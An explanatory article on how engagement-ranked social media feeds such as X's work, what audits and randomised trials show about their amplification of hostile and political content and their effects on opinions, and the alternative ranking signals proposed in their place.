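# Alternatives to engagement-optimised recommender systems and their technical obstacles

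## How an engagement-ranked feed works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Shops and film services use them, but the most publicly debated ones build the feeds of social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Someone who opens one of these apps could in principle see any of millions of recent posts, but will look at perhaps a few dozen. Most large platforms choose these mainly by predicting engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Ordering posts this way is called engagement ranking. Critics say it favours posts that provoke a reaction over posts people would be glad to have read. Researchers have proposed replacements that range from small changes in the ranking formula to language models that search on a user's behalf. Any replacement would have to do the work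 of the present systems quickly and for enormous numbers of people.

Much of what outsiders know about engagement ranking comes from X. In March 2023 the company, then still called Twitter, released a large part of its ranking code. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), judged it an engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use. The early releases left a great deal out. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. In August 2026 X released much more, including working weights and the code that trains the ranking model. Antipov (2026) described this release for a Russian security news site in *Копирование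 ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

### Candidate generation

Large platforms build their feeds in three stages, according to *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which argues for recommenders built on language models. A method that uses little compute retrieves a shortlist of posts, a model that uses more compute scores them, and a final pass adjusts their order.

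The first stage, candidate generation, narrows millions of posts to a shortlist, because scoring them all closely each time somebody opens the app would take too much computation. Bekavac and Mayer report that the shortlist in the 2025 version of X's code held about 1,700 posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,500 for the 2023 version, with about half of the posts coming from accounts the user follows.

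Posts from followed accounts are easy to fetch, since the platform keeps a list of whom each user follows. Finding good posts by strangers is harder, and platforms commonly do it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, a post or a user, chosen so that similar things have similar numbers. In an invented example with two numbers per list, a football fan has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a match report (0.8, 0.2) and a recipe (0.1, 0.9). The dot product, calculated by multiplying two lists position by position and adding the results, is 0.74 for the fan and the match report and 0.18 for the fan and the recipe.

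Real lists are longer. Even a miniature model that X released for experiments uses 256 numbers. X (2026) describes the full procedure in the documentation for its code. One neural network turns the user's features and engagement history into an embedding, a second network turns every post into one, and the system retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. Engineers call this pair of networks a dual encoder.

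The numbers come from training on users' behaviour, and nobody specifies what they stand for. As Lazar and colleagues point out, conventional systems infer what a post is like from how large numbers of users interact with it, so engagement shapes a feed before any scoring begins. Before scoring, X also discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts past an age limit.

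Candidate generation matters to anyone who wants a different feed, because the later stages can only reorder the posts it finds. For example, if the shortlist contains no calm discussion of immigration, changing the scoring formula cannot put one at the top.

### The value model

The second stage gives every post on the shortlist a score. The formula that does so is the value model, and it is usually a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write it as

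score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item, in this case a post. Each fₖ is a signal about that user and post, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives it. Most signals are predicted probabilities. For example, f₁ might be the probability that the user will like the post, and f₂ the probability that she will reply to it. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen signals, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a pause over the post, a block and a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty.

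The predictions come from a model trained on past behaviour. Whenever the feed shows a user a post, the platform logs the user's history, the post, the time and the response, such as whether the user replied. Each record becomes a training example. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) formally defines the inputs as the post, the user's past behaviour and the current context. The formula has no variable for anything the user might say they want.

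X's 2023 system took in several thousand features of users, authors and posts. Its 2026 system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and works from the sequence of a user's past engagements. Narayanan thinks the data matter more than the design, and that two different algorithms trained on the same records will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records.

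Li and Gao distinguish predicting how a user will react, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Carroll and colleagues report that platforms typically choose the weights by A/B test. Engineers keep one random group of users on the current weights, give another random group a new set, and compare the two groups on outcomes the company cares about, such as time spent or the number of people who return. If the new weights do better, everyone gets them. Changing the weights doesn't require retraining a model, and companies do it often, which is why Twitter kept its weights in a separate file from its code in 2023.

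An invented example illustrates how much the ranking depends on these weights. Post A is an insulting political post, post B is a friend's news, and post C is an explainer. A like has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5 throughout, while the weight of a reply drops from 10 to 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 1 |
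|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, insulting political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| B, friend's news | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| C, explainer | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

With the higher reply weight, A comes first. Replies supply 0.60 of its 0.75 score, although the user has only a 6% chance of writing one and might well be writing to complain. With the lower weight, A comes last, even though the forecasts about the user are identical. A leads at any reply weight above 3.75, sits between B and C at weights from 3.75 down to 1.6, and comes last below that.

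Li and Gao point out that in a weighted sum, any signal can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. If a reply has a weight of 10 and a like has a weight of 1, a post that is one percentage point less likely to draw a reply keeps the same score if it is ten points more likely to draw a like. The formula does not account for whether the reply was thoughtful or the like was absent-minded.

The gap between the two kinds of action was wider on the real platform. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27. In the August 2026 weights, a reply was down to 5, a ratio of 10, and the largest positive weight among the familiar actions was 20, for copying a post's link to share it. Negative reactions had weights much further from zero: −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

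Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Some readers missed this distinction, divided 234 (the size of the report weight) by 0.5 (the like weight), and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code within a day, which Antipov relays. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect. On those figures, the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

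The weights have since changed again, so any set of them describes the ranking only at one point in time. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one person's reading of the December 2026 code, a like now has a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72.

### Adjustments after the score

X lowers the score of each additional post by the same author to keep one prolific author from filling the screen. It multiplies each post's score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of posts by that author already placed higher. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones approach 25%. X also applies a multiplier of 0.75 to the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

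In the invented example, these rules can reverse the order that the weights produced. If A comes from a stranger, its score falls from 0.75 to 0.56, which is still above B's 0.50. If A is also its author's second post in the ranking, its score falls to 0.35 and B ranks first.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists X's other adjustments in order. Before limiting repeated authors, X can raise the score of a little-seen post by an author with few followers towards that of posts ranked around fifteenth or sixteenth, which gives newcomers some route into the feed. After the 0.75 discount, X spreads similar posts apart, which lowers the total score somewhat. A separate visibility system then removes posts that break X's rules or look like spam, with stricter rules for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves room for these removals. It inserts advertisements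 last and can move ordinary posts to fit them, because it places advertisements only next to material it considers safe for the advertiser's brand.

Multiplying a post's score does not necessarily multiply its audience by the same amount. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, and Narayanan warned that their reach might have grown by less or more than that. A higher score matters only if it ranks a post above competing posts, and the reactions of the people who then see the post affect later predictions.

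### What engagement measures, and why platforms chose it

Engagement ranking treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. Suppose the user in the example often argues underneath posts like A, but ticks "political insults" in a survey about what she would like to see less of. Her revealed preference, meaning what her behaviour suggests she wants, is for more posts like A. Her stated preference, meaning what she says she wants in a survey, a setting or plain language, is for fewer political insults. Her considered preference is what she would choose with enough information, options and self-control.

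Lazar and colleagues argue that people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to their considered preferences. Many people complain about how heated online arguments are but still engage with posts that outrage them. They may underestimate how much the habit harms them over time, see no better alternative, or act on impulse.

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide to their considered preferences. Someone who asks for long history documentaries may be describing the person she would like to be, and she may skip every one of them. Neither logs nor questionnaires record considered preferences directly, so a system has to infer them from partial evidence, which causes much of the difficulty in building a better feed.

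Platforms still had strong practical reasons to rely on behavioural data. A user who scrolls past 200 posts produces 200 records for each action the model predicts, while a survey question produces at most one answer. Behavioural data also arrives immediately, so engineers can retrain a model or finish an A/B test without waiting months to learn whether users' lives improved.

Signals other than engagement provide much less data. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants represented seven major platforms, three universities and an institute. The paper argues that these signals have a lot of unused potential, but lists the quantity and quality of the data among the main barriers to using them at scale.

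Most large platforms also have a financial reason to rank by engagement. They sell advertising space inside the feed, so a user who stays longer sees more advertisements. A prediction of clicks or viewing time is therefore also a rough prediction of income. Lazar and colleagues note that methods for predicting clicks shaped both Facebook's placement of advertisements and its News Feed.

Few large feeds rank by engagement alone. The value models that Lazar and colleagues describe usually add predicted survey answers and the scores of policy classifiers, which estimate whether a post breaks the platform's rules. Both fit into the weighted sum as extra terms. One fₖ can be the predicted answer to "was this post worth your time?", and another can be the probability that the post is harassment, which is the same for every user and has a negative weight. X also uses a recorded action to push posts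 down, through its large penalties for "not interested".

Feeds can be engagement-optimised to different degrees. A platform may run surveys and publish quality guidelines, yet likes, replies and viewing time may still determine nearly every post's position in its feed if the other terms in the ranking formula have small weights or rarely vary between posts. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this is the case, because most companies do not publish the weights.

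## What engagement ranking has been shown to do

The claim that engagement ranking does harm usually combines three claims: that the ranking favours certain kinds of post, that users don't want those posts, and that seeing them changes users' opinions or how they feel. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, users might enjoy a feed full of insults, and a feed that irritates them every day might not change their political views.

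Researchers measure what a ranking amplifies by comparing a ranked feed with what the same person would have seen without the ranking. They find out whether people want the result by asking them. Finding out whether the ranking changes people is harder, because those who choose a ranked feed may differ from those who avoid it. Researchers have to assign people to feeds at random and compare the groups later.

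Most of these studies compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. X offers both, in tabs called "For you" and "Following", so researchers can compare them without the company's cooperation. This is one reason so much of the evidence concerns X.

### What the ranking amplifies

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts of their ranked feed while hiding them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated both sets in one shuffled list. They judged which emotions each author expressed and how the post made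 them feel. If a post was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the other political side, and how it left them feeling about each side.

Comparing two feeds from the same person matters because people who follow angry accounts would see angry posts under any ranking. Milli and colleagues give the differences in standard deviations of the ratings within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47) and were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each). Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, against 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

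People felt angrier right after reading posts from the ranked feed (0.27) and thought worse of the opposing political side (0.17), but they also felt slightly happier (0.12). Posts from the opposing side made up a larger share of political posts in the ranked feed (16%) than in the chronological one (11%).

The audit covers ten posts per feed at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Readers may also misjudge an author's mood, though labels from the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

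A later audit found that the effect on hostile posts depends heavily on who is looking. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. A language model controlled each account and followed a written persona, one of 14 that the researchers based on census data and a survey of political types. It read posts in both feeds and decided whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or move on. The researchers then calculated an amplification ratio for each type of post:

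amplification = (share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

A ratio of 0% means that a type of post is equally common in both feeds. An asterisk marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
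| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

These are relative changes, so a large percentage can mean few additional posts. The 39% rise in toxic posts takes their share of the feed from 3.9% to about 5.4%, while the 14% rise in political posts adds more than five posts per hundred. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts is statistically significant for toxic and left-leaning posts, but not for polarising ones. Left-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so simply showing people posts they agree with cannot explain the pattern.

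The ranking on X also changes what kinds of accounts people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the chronological and ranked feeds of several hundred American users in 2023. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but only 11% of those in the ranked feeds. The ranked feeds had a larger share of posts from political activists (27% against 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% against 42%). The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feeds and the share of liberal posts 1.0 point higher, although liberal posts were about twice as numerous as conservative ones in both feeds. As one would expect of engagement ranking, posts in the ranked feeds had more likes on average, 13,212 against 2,781.

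### Whether users want it

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. Participants rated posts from the ranked feed slightly higher overall than posts from their chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the evidence in favour of the ranking is much clearer in people's behaviour than in their own ratings.

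Users' small overall preference for what the algorithm chose makes it harder to argue for replacing engagement ranking on their behalf. The ranking seems to serve them tolerably well outside politics but badly within it.

The researchers built a stated-preference feed for each participant by keeping the ten posts that the participant most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile one reduced hostility sharply without making the feed more one-sided. Each feed was drawn from only about twenty posts, half of which the engagement ranking had picked,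 so the result is weak evidence of what a platform could do with its full supply.

In a more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected both feeds from 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a standard psychological survey covering 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, and the researchers assessed which of those values each post expressed (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them.

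The researchers' explanation focuses on replies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, they write that people mostly respond to posts by liking them, but the replies they do write are often to posts that offend their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but they can still dominate a score because X's value model gave a reply a much larger weight than a like. A user who likes thirty posts she agrees with and argues under two she disagrees with may therefore be shown more posts like those two.

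The clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The team attributes this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to, although Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply contain more right-wing posts. The study is observational, so it did not test whether changing the weight on replies would shrink the clash.

This explanation may not account for the whole difference between the parties. In the experiment by Morosini and colleagues, the agents never wrote a reply, yet left-leaning accounts still received many more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning accounts did not. The agents may have sent X a similar signal by opening the replies. If they did not, part of the difference must come from something other than the user's own arguments, such as the behaviour of similar users or the supply of posts.

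### Whether it changes people

Gauthier and colleagues ran their trial on X in the summer of 2023. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed each person was using, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

This amounted to two experiments, each comparing people who switched feeds with people who stayed where they were. The first tested the effect of turning the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed. The second tested the effect of turning it off, among the 3,759 who had started on the ranked feed, X's default. The table gives the effect of switching, in standard deviations. An asterisk again marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

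| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02* |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00* | 0.00* |
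| Low well-being | +0.03* | +0.01* |

Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked feed moved their political opinions to the right. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These effects are small by the usual rule of thumb, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks, and many users spend years on the ranked feed. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

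Affective polarisation, the gap between a person's feelings towards their own political side and the other side, did not change, and neither did the party people said they supported. People's views on that summer's news evidently shifted more easily than their political loyalties.

#### Why switching off did not undo switching on

If removing the algorithm reversed its effect, the combined measure of opinion should have fallen by about 0.12 among people who stopped using it. The estimated change was instead +0.02, from a group three times as large as the one that showed the original shift, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the absence of a fall.

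Gauthier and colleagues found that, among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also followed more activists, and conservative activists accounted for the whole increase. The chronological feeds of people who had been using the ranked version contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of the other group.

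The accounts a user follows through a ranked feed can preserve its effect after she leaves it. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts, none of them run by political activists, and over a year on the ranked feed she discovers and follows 20 activists. If she then switches to a chronological feed with no recommendations, activists still write one in six of the posts she sees, assuming all the accounts post equally often. A researcher who measures her opinions before and after the switch may find no change, because she still sees much of what changed them.

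The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Nobody assigned people to follow particular accounts, and opinions might persist for other reasons, including that people rarely abandon a view just because they have stopped hearing it. The participants who started on the chronological feed had also deliberately left the default, and were somewhat older, better educated and more active on X. Adjusting for those differences did not remove the asymmetry, but a personality difference, such as a stronger wish for control, could still contribute to it.

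#### What the Facebook and Instagram trial could detect

Before the X experiment, the most important evidence came from a trial that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes moving consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Up to three months later, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation or political attitudes. Related trials with Meta that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, did not change political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*,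 a Niskanen Center podcast interview with Guess.

Everyone in the trial had already been using the ranked feed, so any lasting influence it had already had on their opinions, or on which accounts they followed, would have been present in both groups and cancelled out of the comparison. The results therefore don't show that algorithms have no effect on politics, as many readers concluded. The trial corresponds to the right-hand column of the table for X, where the effects on opinion were also indistinguishable from zero.

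Switching a few users to a chronological feed also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. Politicians, publishers and ordinary users still write for an audience that the ranking selects. If ranking rewards angry posts and people respond by writing more of them, the chronological feed will contain more of them too. Milli and colleagues point out that neither the Meta trial nor their own audit measures this effect. Comparisons with a chronological feed could therefore understate what ranking does, since years of ranking have influenced both the posts people write and the accounts they follow.

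Experiments in which people leave a platform avoid part of the problem, because leaving also removes the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation. A similar study in 2020 suggested a fall in support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes much more than its ranking, so neither study isolates the algorithm's effect.

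None of this shows that Facebook's algorithm shifted opinions. Nobody has published the equivalent switch-on experiment for Facebook, and its result might also be zero. The Meta trial does indicate that giving existing users a chronological feed is unlikely to make them less polarised within a few months, which is important for anyone designing a replacement.

### Well-being and minors

The evidence on well-being is much thinner than the public argument about it. In the randomised trial on X (last row of the table), spending seven weeks on one feed rather than the other made no detectable difference to how satisfied people were with their lives. Milli and colleagues recorded anger at individual posts, which people can feel many times a day without becoming less content overall. The X trial compared two types of feed, so it did not test whether using X at all is good or bad for people.

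Neither study is a substitute for research on teenagers. Milli and colleagues studied only adults, and participants in the X trial averaged about 50 years old. Teenagers also spend much of their time on video platforms, which may affect them differently from a feed of mostly political text.

Most of the new information about minors has come from litigation. At a federal trial that opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, lawyers for 29 US states accused Meta of covering up internal research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). One internal document described young users as "the best ones" and another called teenagers "hooked" (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Earlier that year, The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026)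 had reported on embarrassing company documents from two sets of California cases. Instagram head Adam Mosseri testified that it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety (Bell, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, 2026). Meta settled with the states, according to a later headline on ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026).

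These documents are mainly evidence of what people inside the company believed and what they did about it. That matters in court, where liability can depend on what a company knew. The documents are weaker evidence about cause. An employee who writes that teenagers are hooked might be summarising a careful experiment, a survey in which unhappy teenagers reported heavy use, or an impression from a meeting. Such a survey would not show whether Instagram makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use Instagram more.

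Even proof that Instagram harms teenagers would not show that its ranking is responsible, because the app also exposes them to notifications, public like counts, an endless supply of posts, and contact with other teenagers. Isolating the effect of ranking would require giving comparable groups of young users the same app with different rankings and following them for months. Meta could run such a study far more easily than anyone outside the company. But Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that unredacted court documents describe Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

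### From X's algorithm to engagement ranking in general

The trial on X showed that its algorithm, as it stood in 2023, moved some people's opinions to the right. The trial alone does not establish that optimising for engagement caused the shift, because switching from "Following" to "For you" changes several things at once. The ranked feed adds posts from strangers as well as reordering the rest, and in 2023 it also included the company's own adjustments, such as favouring paying subscribers. The trial also took place on a platform with an unusually political set of users and an owner with strong political views.

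Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from the Milli audit in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to try to separate some of these influences. They used a sample balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning participants and counted how many of them saw each account in each feed. Right-leaning accounts gained viewers in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost them. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, gained the most viewers. His posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179.

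The researchers then fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. Accounts gained viewers if they posted more agitating material, and gained still more if Musk had replied to them or reposted them. Once the model included these factors and verification status, being right-leaning made no difference. Right-leaning accounts had benefited because they posted more agitating material and because Musk interacted with them about twice as often as expected by chance. Left-leaning accounts still lost viewers after the same adjustments.

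Engagement ranking could explain part of this, since agitating posts draw replies. Musk's role is harder to classify. Posts he replies to may attract many reactions, so that any engagement ranking would promote them, or the company may have favoured accounts near his own. A regression on visible behaviour cannot distinguish the two explanations. He may also have noticed these accounts because the feed showed them to him, so his attention cannot be treated as independent of the ranking.

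Musk's ownership cannot explain everything. A 2022 study of about two million users, conducted by Twitter's researchers and outside academics before he bought the company, found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) notes that the same study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified them. Whether researchers find a political bias, and how large it is, can depend on whether they measure amplification by party, politician or post.

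Studies of other platforms provide a partial check on the findings from X, since their owners and users differ. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with artificial accounts, which found partisan skews there too. Removing the ranked feed increased the amount of political content on Facebook and Instagram, whereas on X the ranked feed is the more political one, so whether engagement ranking favours politics seems to depend on the platform. The findings on incivility are more consistent, as the ranked feed contained more of it on Facebook and more angry, hostile or toxic posts on X.

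This suggests that engagement ranking is more likely to increase hostility across platforms than to favour the same political side on each. The weight given to replies is a plausible cause of the hostility. The rightward shift on X probably depended more on which posts were available, who was provoking whom and what the company chose to promote. The same formula might have shifted opinion to the left on a platform where the most provocative accounts leaned left.

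A direct test would keep the platform, owner and users the same and change only what the ranking rewards. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, described one such change in response to the study by Epstein and colleagues. He said the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. In July 2026, he said, the company multiplied the weight on that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If that is accurate, one weight in the value model accounted for most of the ragebait. X has published no data with the claim, and nobody outside the company can tell how it measured ragebait or what else changed that month.

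Outside researchers can get closer to such a test by reordering a real feed in the user's browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and it shifted users' affective polarisation. Seven weeks of switching between X's own two feeds had left affective polarisation unchanged.

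## Choosing what to rank for instead

If Bier's figures are right, X got rid of most of its ragebait by changing one weight. That doesn't settle what the weights should reward. Any replacement still has to order the feed, so it needs a score for each post. The score can be based on when the post was published, raters' judgments or survey answers, the reactions of opposing groups, a list of human values, or a slider the user moves. Most of these can be added to the existing weighted sum as an extra term, so a platform can adopt them gradually and in combination.

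### Chronological order

A chronological feed ranks posts by the time they were posted, so it needs no predictions and no records of behaviour. Users can check the order themselves, and a company cannot quietly change it to favour its owner or advertisers.

Several companies have kept some users on a nearly chronological feed for months or years, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that these users spend substantially less time on the platform. In the 2020 trial with Meta, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group, which dates from 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A company will count this as a loss, though some users might welcome it.

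The chronological feed's effect on content is harder to defend. It raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. The ranked feeds in these comparisons ranked posts by quality as well as predicted engagement, so people who left them also lost some of the platform's filtering.

Sorting by time also favours accounts that post often, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) point out in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. An account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of the feed as one that posts once. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's follow-up commentary to its Better Feeds policy proposals, adds that the method makes little sense for services such as Netflix and Spotify, where few people want the newest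 item first. The trial on X also suggested that a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts that the ranked feed led its user to follow.

### Quality scores

A quality score rates the post itself and is usually the same for every viewer. Platforms get these scores from paid raters, classifiers trained on raters' judgements, or rules of thumb. Google pays people to judge web pages against written guidelines. YouTube predicts whether a video is authoritative or tabloid-style, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Sill, a news aggregator for Bluesky and Mastodon users, counts how many people in the user's network have shared a link, which is still engagement data but comes from people the user picked.

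Platforms need these scores because posts with higher predicted engagement are often lower in quality. Many participants in the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* had found this on their own platforms, some most strongly in political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to push political posts up the feed.

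The best argument for quality scores is that their benefits to engagement can take months or years to appear. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the scores of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. Companies typically run A/B tests for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature, and a test that short could have counted against quality in both cases.

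Somebody still has to decide how to score quality, which depends partly on the viewer. Most people can watch a diet video without harm, but a feed full of them could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Scores based on a website's reputation favour established publishers over new ones, regardless of what the new ones publish.

### Asking users about individual posts

Platforms can also use item-level surveys, which ask users about individual posts with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" The platform chooses users and posts at random, so the answers do not come mainly from the small group that does most of the liking and commenting. Very few posts get an answer, so the platform trains a model on these answers to predict what any user would say about any post, just as it predicts likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys this way.

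In the earlier example, with a reply weight of 10, the insulting post A scored 0.75, the friend's news B 0.50 and the explainer C 0.33. Suppose the model predicts that the user would call A worth her time with probability 0.1, B with 0.7 and C with 0.8. The platform multiplies each prediction by a survey weight w and adds the result to that post's old score.

| Post | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
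|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, insulting political post | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| B, friend's news | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| C, explainer | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.93 |

B passes A once w exceeds 0.42, and C passes A once w exceeds 0.6. C passes B only when w exceeds 1.7, because the user values the two almost equally and B gets far more likes. A weight of 0.2 would not change the order of the three posts.

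The example makes the method look better than it is, because its predictions are much sharper than real ones. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. If half of all answers are "yes" and the predictions are well calibrated, a correlation of 0.2 implies that most predictions lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the model predicted 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, B would need a weight above 2.5 to pass A, six times as much as before. A larger weight also multiplies the model's errors. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

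Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. To address this, YouTube used a five-point scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

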